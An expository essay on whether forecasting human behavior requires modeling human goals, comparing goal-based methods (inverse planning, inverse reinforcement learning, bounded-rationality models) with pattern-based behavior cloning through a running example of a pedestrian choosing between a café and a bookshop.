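# Does Forecasting Human Behavior Require Modeling Human Goals?

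## What the question means

Behavior forecasting means estimating what people will do next from their past actions and current circumstances. Robot designers need to predict where pedestrians will go so that machines can stay out of their way, economists want to predict purchases and gambles, and game programmers want to predict human opponents' moves. Some forecasting systems infer a person's goal and use it to predict the next action. Others learn how people usually behave and have no variable that represents a goal.

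A woman is walking east along a street with a café near its eastern end and a bookshop near its western end. One forecaster extends her motion, predicting that her next step will be another pace east because she has been moving east at a steady pace. Another infers her destination. Walking east makes sense for someone going to the café and little sense for someone going to the bookshop, so this forecaster concludes that she is probably going to the café and that her next step will bring her closer to it. The two forecasts agree until she reaches the café door, where the first forecaster predicts that she will walk past and the second predicts that she will go in. They also differ if roadwork blocks the sidewalk ahead of her. But a forecaster with records of many earlier walkers, most of whom slowed down at that door and went in, could also predict that she will go in, without any notion of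 a destination.

### Goals, rewards and values

A *predictor* is any system, including each forecaster on the street, that uses past behavior and circumstances to give probabilities for what a person will do next. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The woman's policy might put most of the probability on stepping east when the sidewalk is clear and on crossing the road when it is not, without including her reasons. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person is acting to bring about in a given episode, here being in the café. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model "inverse" if it runs from a person's actions to her goals and beliefs, and "forward" if it runs from goals and beliefs to actions. Forecasting the woman's next step from her goal requires an inverse model to infer that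 she is trying to get to the café and a forward model to predict the step she will take to get there.

A *reward function* is a numerical score for states or actions that stands for what an agent wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formulation, in which the worth of a whole course of action is the sum of the scores along the way:

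$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action at that step, and $\xi$ is the whole sequence of states and actions. For the woman, a simple reward function would give a large positive score to being in the café and a small negative one to every step. If the sidewalk is closed, her old policy may be useless, but the same scores still determine the best way around. Researchers use "reward" for several things, so goals, intentions, desires and values all end up under one label. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the desirability of a state in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, the usefulness of a state as a means to something else, and the marking of a goal.

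*Human values* are what people care about across situations and would endorse on reflection. The first half of that definition is close to the one psychologists use. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share: they are beliefs tied to feeling, they refer to desirable goals, they transcend specific actions and situations, they serve as standards for judging, people rank them by importance, and that ranking guides action when several are at stake. "Goal" here means something as broad as social equality, rather than something as specific as reaching a shop. The European Social Survey (2023) gives honesty and obedience as examples of values that transcend situations, since they may matter at work, at school, in sports and politics, and with family or strangers.

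The café fails that test. The woman could make the same walk because she promised to meet a friend, because the coffee is cheap, or because she wants to be left alone for an hour. If she is keeping a promise, the same value could take her somewhere else next week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that promises are also awkward to write as a reward function, because the reward depends only on the current state and action. The reward can't depend on her promise unless the description of the state includes it. Reflection matters too, because a person who goes to the café every morning out of a habit she would like to break has a goal that conflicts with her values.

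### Three separate questions

One accurate predictor with no goal variable would show that forecasting people doesn't require modeling their goals, though only in the conditions where it did well. Ho and Griffiths want a model of human decisions to be accurate in the context at hand and to generalize to other contexts, and they observe that theories have tended to improve on one while getting worse on the other. So a forecaster who uses records of earlier walkers might do as well all year as one who infers where people are going, then do worse on the day a café moves across the road.

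Whether representations of goals *arise* in accurate predictors is a separate question. A neural network trained only on walkers' tracks could develop an internal representation of a walker's destination, because the destination helps predict every later step. The destination is a *latent variable*, meaning that it isn't observed directly but inferring it helps explain what is observed. One network could represent it even if another predicted equally well without it.

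The question also matters for alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values. Suppose the network tracks the woman's destination. A household robot with only that information would keep clearing her way to the café after her friend had called to cancel. Alignment needs something closer to her promise to meet her friend, and forecasting her walk doesn't guarantee that the network represents that promise.

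People pursue goals, but three further claims each need their own evidence. The first is that a good predictor of people must therefore contain their goals. The second is that a predictor containing their goals also contains what they value. The third is that an AI system can then aim at what they value.

### Predicting people from physics alone

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of predicting something by its goals. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction. Taking the *physical stance* means applying the laws of physics to a thing's physical makeup and the forces on it. Taking the *design stance* means ignoring the makeup and assuming that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, as long as it is working as designed.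 Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. This strategy narrows a chess player's many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones, but it is much worse at predicting a stockbroker's exact trades.

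Robert Nozick, another philosopher, objected with a thought experiment about Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything people do by following the particles, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. Dennett grants that they could do this, setting quantum indeterminacy aside. That is a large concession, because if physics alone could in principle predict every human movement, then goals are not, in principle, necessary for predicting people.

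Dennett argues that Martians who predicted human behavior from physics alone would still miss something. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact motions of his fingers on the phone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. Countless other finger motions and other words, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who see only particles cannot see that all of these are the same order. Their physical description of the world would include everything people value, but would not identify it.

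A second story is about how much computation a prediction takes. A Martian and an Earthling both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the phone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to compute such things as the braking that averts a collision at an intersection five miles away. Dennett (1991) makes the same point in *Real Patterns* with a thrown brick. We can easily predict that a person will duck, but trying to do so by tracing photons to the eye and neurotransmitters to the muscles is hopeless. For any forecaster with limited computing power, then, modeling goals may be close to indispensable, even though the Martians can do without it.

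This shortcut may not be peculiar to minds. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley reply that Dennett's Martian would be just as baffled by a rock. An Earthling glances at a rugged slope, sees nothing for a rock to catch on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down, while the Martian has to simulate every bounce. With both minds and rocks, the Earthling can foresee the end more easily than the next moment, and can then fill in the middle from the end.

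Their own example is a "blob" that tends to end up under whichever of two chutes a ball drops from. Half the releases send the ball left 99 percent of the time, the other half send it right 99 percent of the time, and the blob ends up under the correct chute 90 percent of the time. Although we know nothing about how the blob works, we can infer that it travels left at least 78 percent of the time after a release of the first kind. The blob misses in 10 percent of all cases, so even if every miss came after those releases, it would miss in 20 percent of them. Subtracting a generous 2 percent for the ball's own errors leaves 78 percent. I find no goals in the premises, only a regularity about where the blob ends up. I think the right way to deflate Dennett's story is to say that forecasting from a destination is useful when destinations are more regular than steps, and that whether they are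 is an empirical matter.

Forecasters also differ in how much error they will tolerate. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise and works much harder for each prediction. Both can get rich from their bets. A goal is often a pattern like Jones's, easy to use but rough, while the method of a large network with enough data may be closer to Brown's.

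Dennett distinguishes the empirical claim that behavior fits a pattern of beliefs and desires from the empirical claim that a matching pattern exists inside the brain. He thinks the first is beyond serious doubt, but cautions that the second could still be false. This caution applies to predictors as well as people.

### Physics, patterns and planning

In robotics, *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) surveys work on pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles and sorts forecasting methods into three families by how they model motion.

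*Physics-based* methods apply explicit equations of motion to a person's current state. The simplest is the constant-velocity model, which assumes that people keep their speed and direction apart from random variation. The forecaster who extends the woman's motion uses this model. *Pattern-based* methods use recorded trajectories to learn either a rule for the next step, which the system applies repeatedly, or a distribution over whole paths. The survey includes *behavior cloning* in this group. Behavior cloning trains a model to reproduce recorded actions directly from the situations in which people took them. *Planning-based* methods estimate where a person is likely to be going and compute ways of getting there. Some use a reward function that the designer wrote beforehand, and others estimate one from observed behavior, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

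*Goal-based forecasting* infers what a person is trying to achieve and derives their next actions from that. It covers the planning family and related methods outside robotics. *Pattern-based forecasting* relies on learned regularities and has no variable designed to stand for a goal.

Real systems often combine these approaches. The social force model, which Rudenko and colleagues classify as physics-based, treats a pedestrian as a particle repelled by other people and obstacles and attracted to a goal. Some planning methods use physics to model how a person moves from one state to the next, and some physics-based methods have parameters tuned on data. Rudenko and colleagues classify each hybrid by its main modeling method, so the label alone doesn't reliably show whether the method includes a goal.

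Some newer forecasting methods still combine learning from data with explicit modeling of goals. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) reports that pedestrian forecasting has almost completely moved from physics-based models to data-driven ones. Yet in one of the strategies it describes, target-conditioned prediction, a network learns from data but represents long-term goals or intermediate waypoints as explicit latent variables.

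Assuming that people have goals is also different from modeling those goals. Rudenko and colleagues assume throughout that people move purposefully and close to optimally, because the prediction problem would otherwise be much harder or even ill-posed. That assumption applies even to the constant-velocity model, which does not represent goals.

### What would count as evidence

Accuracy on the next step cannot show whether a predictor models goals, because a predictor can get that step right without modeling them. The clearest evidence is an explicit variable, such as a list of candidate destinations with a probability for each. This shows that the designers included a goal, but not that the forecasts depend on it, because a network can learn to give the variable very little weight.

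Where there is no such variable, one can change the conditions and see how the forecasts change. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a similar test for agents: a system counts as trying to influence an outcome only if it would adapt its behavior under different circumstances, which rules out a rock that happens to block a stream. Applied to predictors, the test might involve moving the café across the road. A predictor that models destinations should forecast that the woman will cross, while one that has memorized the old path should forecast that she will go to the old door. The change has to be new to the predictor, because one trained on many examples of relocated cafés would also pass by using a learned pattern.

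Behavioral tests also leave room for interpretation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines the stances mathematically. A "device" is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something described by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from behavior alone. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more permissive, holding that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways.

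The remaining option is to examine a network's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from that activity. A successful probe shows only that the activity carries the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four things that people conflate under the word "representation": an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. A state can have the first three properties and still play no part in behavior.

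Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal state by altering that state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves. Probes could read from its activity whether each square was black, white or blank, but the network might not have been using that information. When researchers changed the internal state, the network's moves changed, which is evidence that it was using the information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a requirement that the state can be wrong, meaning that patching in activity from another input should predictably lead the network to mistake one case for the other.

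On the street, that would mean replacing the state that indicates "café" with one that indicates "bookshop" and checking whether the forecast turns west. But a constant-velocity model would pass this test, because its stored velocity indicates which shop the woman is heading for, and reversing that velocity reverses the forecast. The test needs a case in which she temporarily walks away from her destination, such as a detour west around the roadwork. If the state still indicates "café" while she walks west, and replacing it changes the forecast of where she goes after she clears the barrier, then it is hard to describe that state as anything other than a goal.

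## How goal-based forecasting works

In a goal-based forecaster, the forward model is a planner, which computes how someone would get to a given destination. The inverse model is used to infer the destination from the person's steps by running the planner in reverse. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, the cognitive scientists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe call this combination *inverse planning*, by analogy with the idea that vision is computer graphics run in reverse. They proposed it as a theory of how people understand one another and tested it against human judgments, but the same formulas also work as a forecasting algorithm.

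### From steps to goals and back

The forecaster starts with a list of possible goals and a *prior* for each, meaning its probability before the person moves. For each goal, the planner assigns a value to every action. Baker and colleagues write this value as $Q_{g,w}(s,a)$, which measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$ for someone with goal $g$ in environment $w$. It equals the value of the place the action leads to minus the cost of the action. On a street where every pace has the same cost and the costs stop at the destination, the best action is the one that leaves the shortest distance to walk.

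People don't always take the best action. The usual way to allow for this is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better actions more often, with probability growing exponentially in an action's value:

$$P(a \mid s, g, w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_{g,w}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{g,w}(s,a')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When $\beta$ is zero, the person is equally likely to pick any action, and when it is high, they almost always pick the best one.

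That formula runs from goals to actions. Bayes' rule turns it around. After $t$ observed actions, the probability of each goal is proportional to its prior times the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way:

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}, w) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g, w)$$

The forecast is then an average over goals. The forecaster asks what someone with each goal would do next and weights the answers by how probable the goals now are:

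$$P(a_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t+1}, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{g} P(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, g, w')\, P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}, w)$$

The environment in the last formula is $w'$ rather than $w$ because it may have changed since the forecaster made its observations.

### The café and the bookshop

Suppose that the woman on the street can step only east or west, that the café and the bookshop have equal priors, and that $\beta$ is 1. If the café is $d$ paces to the east, a step east leaves $d-1$ paces and a step west leaves $d+1$. For someone going to the café,

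$$P(\text{east} \mid \text{café}) = \frac{e^{-(d-1)}}{e^{-(d-1)} + e^{-(d+1)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

The distance $d$ cancels, so how far away the café is doesn't matter. Someone going to the bookshop would step east with probability 0.12.

After she takes one step east, the probability that her goal is the café is 0.88, and the forecast probability of another step east is $0.88 \times 0.88 + 0.12 \times 0.12$, or 0.79. A second step east raises these probabilities to 0.98 and 0.87.

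Now roadwork closes the sidewalk a few paces ahead of her, and the only way around it is a crossing two paces behind her. If she can see the barrier, a step west is now the best step toward the café as well as the bookshop, so the forecast reverses.

| What has happened | Probability of café | Probability that next step is east |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step east | 0.88 | 0.79 |
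| Two steps east | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Two steps east, then roadwork ahead | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The forecaster has no record of anyone walking around a barrier here. It remeasures the distances on the new map and keeps its goal probabilities. These don't change as she walks back to the crossing, because a person going to either shop would walk west. At the crossing she can go east, go west or cross the road. Crossing the road is the best move if she is going to the café and a bad one if she is going to the bookshop, and the formulas give it a probability of 0.77.

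Predicting this detour takes more than a goal variable. Baker and colleagues discuss earlier systems that learned a separate policy for each goal from observed behavior. Such a system can infer a goal and predict the next action on a familiar map, but its policies don't adapt when the map changes. It would infer that the woman wants to reach the café but still predict that she will walk into the roadwork.

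### Goals that change on the way

A model that assumes a fixed goal accumulates evidence without limit. If the woman takes ten steps east and then turns around, she has to take ten steps west before the model gives the two shops equal probability again. It treats the first nine steps west as mistakes by someone who still wants coffee.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, therefore considered goals that can change during an episode and goals with subgoals along the way. If the woman has a one-in-ten chance of switching shops before each step, a single step west after a long walk east is enough to lower the probability that she is heading for the café to about 0.51. But the more freely goals can change, the less the earlier steps matter. Baker and colleagues show that in the limit their model becomes a simple heuristic based on low-level motion cues,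 so inferring a goal adds little to watching which way someone is moving.

*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) presents a forecaster of this kind for robots. It scores each step by how much the step lengthens the trip compared with the shortest path, which gives the same numbers as the café example when the paper's version of $\beta$ is 1. The algorithm also estimates $\beta$ as it goes. This matters because with $\beta$ at 1, the model predicts that even a person who certainly wants the café will turn back at 12 percent of her steps, which is far too often for a real pedestrian. With $\beta$ at 3, she would turn back at about one step in 400.

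In 500 simulated trials with changing goals, a version of the algorithm with a fixed goal and a fixed $\beta$ picked the right grid area for the target's future position 33 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 34 percent when the algorithm only estimated $\beta$, 55 percent when it only allowed the goal to change, and 61 percent when it did both. Yin and colleagues generated the targets' movements from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes. The results therefore show that the algorithm can recover changing goals when its assumptions hold, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people move that way.

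### Learning preferences from routes

So far the planner has assumed that walkers care only about distance. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates what they care about from the routes they take. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the classic version to predict the routes of taxi drivers (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008).

They described each route $\zeta$ by a list of features $f_\zeta$, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. A list of weights $\theta$ gives the reward for each feature, and the reward of the route is the weighted sum. The aim is to find weights under which the model's routes have the same features, on average, as the recorded ones. Many different distributions over routes would pass that test. The *principle of maximum entropy* picks the one that shows no preference beyond what the matching requires, which turns out to be

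$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^{\top} f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to whole routes instead of single steps. Learning then consists of repeated small corrections, each in the direction

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the average of the features over the recorded routes. If real drivers make fewer hard left turns than the model predicts, the weight on hard left turns goes down. The weights stop changing when the predicted averages match the recorded ones.

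Choosing among whole routes gives different forecasts from choosing step by step. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road before splitting. A driver who is equally likely to take either road at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the step-by-step result as a defect because they think equally good routes should be equally likely, regardless of where the roads split.

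The data came from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a road map with over 300,000 segments. When the model was given the start and destination of a trip outside its training data, its most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77 percent for a step-by-step model and 72 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing the destination and assuming that the driver wanted to get there quickly, while what the model learned about drivers' preferences added seven percentage points.

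The weights don't depend on the destination, so the same weights apply to every trip. When the destination is unknown, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible destination, as before. A destination becomes more likely if the driver has moved closer to it by a sensible route, and less likely if the driver has wasted effort in getting there.

Researchers first applied goal-based forecasting to pedestrians before data-driven models became dominant in the field. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) estimated how much pedestrians prefer or avoid features of their surroundings, so that a robot could plan paths that disrupted people less. Because these preferences are tied to features rather than to places, the method can forecast movement after the furniture is rearranged or in a different building.

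*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) applied goal-based forecasting to video. Software labeled each patch of ground in 92 clips as grass, pavement, sidewalk, car and so on, and the model learned how much people liked or avoided each. It forecast that pedestrians would keep to the sidewalk even where cutting across a parking lot was shorter. Given the start and destination, it beat a model that used the same features but considered only the next step, and another that counted which way people had gone from each spot. The counting model needed far more data, and with too few recorded paths its forecasts became a random walk.

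Many different reward functions can explain the same routes, including one that scores everything zero. This often doesn't matter for forecasting, because any reward function that reproduces the behavior is sufficient.

### When people plan badly

Boltzmann rationality treats every mistake as independent, but real mistakes often have lasting causes, such as a plan that stopped too early or a wrong idea of how something works. Researchers have addressed this by adding such causes to the model.

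*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that people rarely plan all the way to their goal. In one of the paper's mazes, a player who wants a blue gem uses her only key on the first door in the way, without noticing that she needed to collect two more keys first, so she can no longer reach the gem. An observer can still tell that she wanted the gem, although a perfect planner with that goal would never have used the key there.

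The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm assumes that a person looks ahead through a limited, random number of possible positions, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. SIPS keeps several hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the person does. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or does something the plan didn't include, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

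This made SIPS much faster than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In the gem mazes, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, while the standard method took 154 seconds and did no better than chance. Three-quarters of the way through a route, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74 percent of the time. A version of the standard method that had access to the routes in advance reached 80 percent, so the main gain is in computation. On routes from five human volunteers, SIPS was right 79 percent of the time in the mazes and 73 percent in a task of spelling words with blocks. These results are encouraging because SIPS had no information about how the volunteers planned, but five people is a small sample.

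A person may also plan well from false beliefs. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so someone steering a spacecraft in a video game may brake too late every time. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, model such a player as nearly optimal in an imaginary world. The player's action values obey

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

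where $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. Earlier methods put the real physics in place of $T$ and solved for the reward $R$. Reddy and colleagues first watch people do tasks whose rewards are known and solve for $T$, the physics that the player seems to believe in. They then use those beliefs to infer what the player wants in new tasks.

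One task is not enough to infer what a player believes about how a game works. If the only task is to reach a flag, a player who believes that every button leads to the flag might press any of them, so that belief fits any behavior. Researchers can address this by using several tasks or by assuming that the player's beliefs are not too far from the truth. In a study of 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander, the physics they were inferred to believe in explained their actions better than the real physics did. But the method needs to know people's goals in some tasks before it can infer them in others.

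Other errors are habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can take three routes to the office, with rewards of 5, 4 and 1. Boltzmann rationality gives the best route a probability of 72 percent. For four days she takes the second-best route. Because her goal and the rewards are already known, the model has nothing to update, and on the fifth day it still gives a 72 percent probability to the best route, which she has never taken.

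Their remedy is to assume that people choose a whole policy $\pi$ and stick to it, with better policies more probable:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. This formula acts as a prior over policies, and each action the person takes shifts probability toward the policies that would have produced it. After four days, the model assigns her usual route a probability of 73 percent.

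Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The new model predicted them almost as well as behavior cloning with far less data, since it needed no recordings of earlier players and adapted to each person within a game of under three minutes. However, it had to be given the reward, which is easy to specify in Overcooked but much harder to specify for people on a street.

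The assumption that a person who did something once will do it again improved the forecasts here. Both models already had the players' goal, so the improvement did not come from a better idea of it. The fast version of the forecaster is a neural network that learned to predict the next action from patterns in thousands of simulated games. A model of goals generated those games, with policies drawn from the prior.

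### What the method costs

Someone has to write the list of goals, and the probabilities over that list always add up to one. Suppose the woman is really going to a bus stop beyond the café. After a few steps, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the café. Once she has passed it, both shops are behind her, so each further step east is equally improbable for either goal and the café remains the more probable one. At every step, the model gives an 88 percent chance that she will turn around. It cannot detect that a goal is missing from the list. Yin and colleagues avoid choosing destinations one by one by placing 45 candidates along the edges of the map and around the middle, but this works only when goals are places. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their finite goal sets an important limitation, since people can pursue endlessly many goals.

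Goal-based forecasting can be fast on a small map, where a program can work out all the shortest distances beforehand. The forecaster of Yin and colleagues handled 150 goals in about five milliseconds per step, and Kitani's model could swap start and destination so that adding goals took no extra time. More complex tasks don't allow such shortcuts. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a person built a structure together, each knowing only how it should look from one side. Boltzmann rationality could require solving a separate decision problem for each goal the person might have. Mangalindan and colleagues replaced the planner with a large language model, which generates plausible actions for each goal and compares them with what the person did. In a pilot with five participants, teams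 needed fewer steps with this inference than without it. The system still uses an explicit list of goals, but its predictions of how people pursue them come from a model trained on text.

The planner can also be wrong about which routes people take. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person whose grocery store is to the northeast and workplace to the southeast. Two equally short routes lead to the store, and she always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. If she sets off east one morning, a planner that considers only distance would rate the store and the workplace equally likely, but anyone who knows her habits would say she is going to work.

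GRAIL learns one policy for each goal from recorded trips, then infers the goal of a new trip by finding the policy that fits it best, without using a planner. Elhadad and colleagues simulated the park example on a small grid and showed each system the first 20 to 40 percent of a route. GRAIL identified every goal correctly. A system that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is about what guessing would achieve. When the simulated walkers did take the shortest path, the efficient-route system did better than GRAIL if there were few goals and little of the route was visible. With four goals and a tenth of the route, it scored 0.72 and the best version of GRAIL scored 0.64.

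The park example is evidence against planning by distance more than against planning in general. A planner that had learned a reward for walking through parks, as Kitani's learned one for sidewalks, could also have distinguished the two trips. GRAIL can distinguish them without anyone having to specify parks as a feature, but it needs recorded trips for every goal, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test it in environments that change. If the park closed, GRAIL's policy for the grocery store would still lead north through the gate.

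## How forecasting from patterns works

To train GRAIL, someone has to sort the recorded trips by destination, but pattern-based forecasting doesn't need the destinations. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) compares methods of modeling behavior by the parts each one includes. Every form of inverse reinforcement learning it compares has a parameter for what the person is trying to achieve, while behavior cloning has no such parameter.

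### Learning the next step

The training data for behavior cloning are pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that someone took in it. In the simplest version, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it, training picks the policy that gets the fewest recorded actions wrong. In practice, most systems minimize the *log loss*, which also takes account of how confident the model was:

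$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)$$

The data consist of $n$ recordings of $T$ steps each, and the model's loss at each step is higher when it gave the recorded action a lower probability. Suppose 80 of 100 earlier walkers who reached the café door went in. A model that gives "goes in" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.93, because the model gave a probability of only 0.01 to what the other 20 walkers did. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the recorded frequency.

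*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example, a network trained to predict players' actions in a small grid world. Its input is a series of pictures of the grid, each 70 pixels square. One part extracts visual features, another carries information forward from earlier pictures, and the network outputs a probability for each of six actions.

*Next-step sequence prediction* uses everything that has happened so far as the situation. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of next-step probabilities:

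$$P(a_1, \ldots, a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Language models learn text this way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats their training as a special case of behavior cloning. To forecast ten steps ahead, the model predicts one step, adds it to the history as though it had happened, and repeats this until it reaches the tenth.

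### Why errors compound

The model trains only on real histories, but in a long forecast most of the history is its own output. A mistake can then lead to a history unlike any in the training data.

Suppose the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while the history is still correct, and that after its first mistake every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ mistakes in all, so the expected total is at most

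$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

This bound grows with the square of the horizon $T$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is 0.055 mistakes over ten steps and about 5 over a hundred. If one mistake didn't make later ones more likely, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives the quadratic result for machines that imitate an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound as $T^2\varepsilon$ and points out that some problems do produce quadratic growth, including a simple one of predicting the next output in a sequence.

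One bad prediction might place the woman a step off the curb, where nobody in the recorded data walked. The model has little basis for predicting her next step from there and may move her farther into the traffic. A goal-based forecaster also builds on its own earlier predictions, but its planner can work out a route to the café from the middle of the road. If the forecaster is wrong about which shop she is heading for, the planned route may be sensible but will lead to the wrong shop.

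Ross, Gordon and Bagnell later proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. This works well when the expert is a driver in a video game. It is much harder to use for forecasting pedestrians, because nobody can ask a pedestrian what she would have done from a spot she never reached.

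The quadratic bound is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues show that it is often too pessimistic. They assume that the model uses the same parameters at every step, trains on the log loss, and is flexible enough to represent the expert's policy. If the expert also always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound on the model's shortfall grows only in proportion to the horizon. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the horizon. Quadratic growth is still possible when the expert's behavior varies within the same situation, as people's does.

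The assumption about flexibility also matters. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the real behavior (*misspecification*), log-loss training can settle on a much worse setting than the best one available, even with unlimited data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like steering angles, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in stable, well-behaved systems.

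Taking fewer steps can limit the damage. Simchowitz and colleagues found that imitators did better when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Similarly, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned to forecast prices on the prediction market Polymarket were more accurate when they forecast the price 24 hours ahead directly than when they worked forward step by step, even when the step-by-step forecasts were given the real trading activity. More training can also help. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), a model generated sequences of 500 market messages, and a further round of training cut their accumulated divergence from real sequences by 26 percent.

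### Matching inverse planning without a goal

A goal-based forecast sums over the possible goals, so it depends only on the map and the steps so far. A network could therefore learn to compute the forecast directly from those inputs.

On the open street with two shops, the probability that the woman's next step is east depends only on how many more steps she has taken east than west. If real walkers behaved exactly as the goal-based model assumes, anyone who tallied enough of them would arrive at the model's probabilities without knowing that the street had shops. Behavior cloning with the log loss would find them too, because that loss rewards matching the recorded frequencies. This is called *amortized inference*. The network does the heavy computation once, in training, and afterwards produces the answer in a single pass. Laidlaw and Dragan's fast forecaster for Overcooked works this way.

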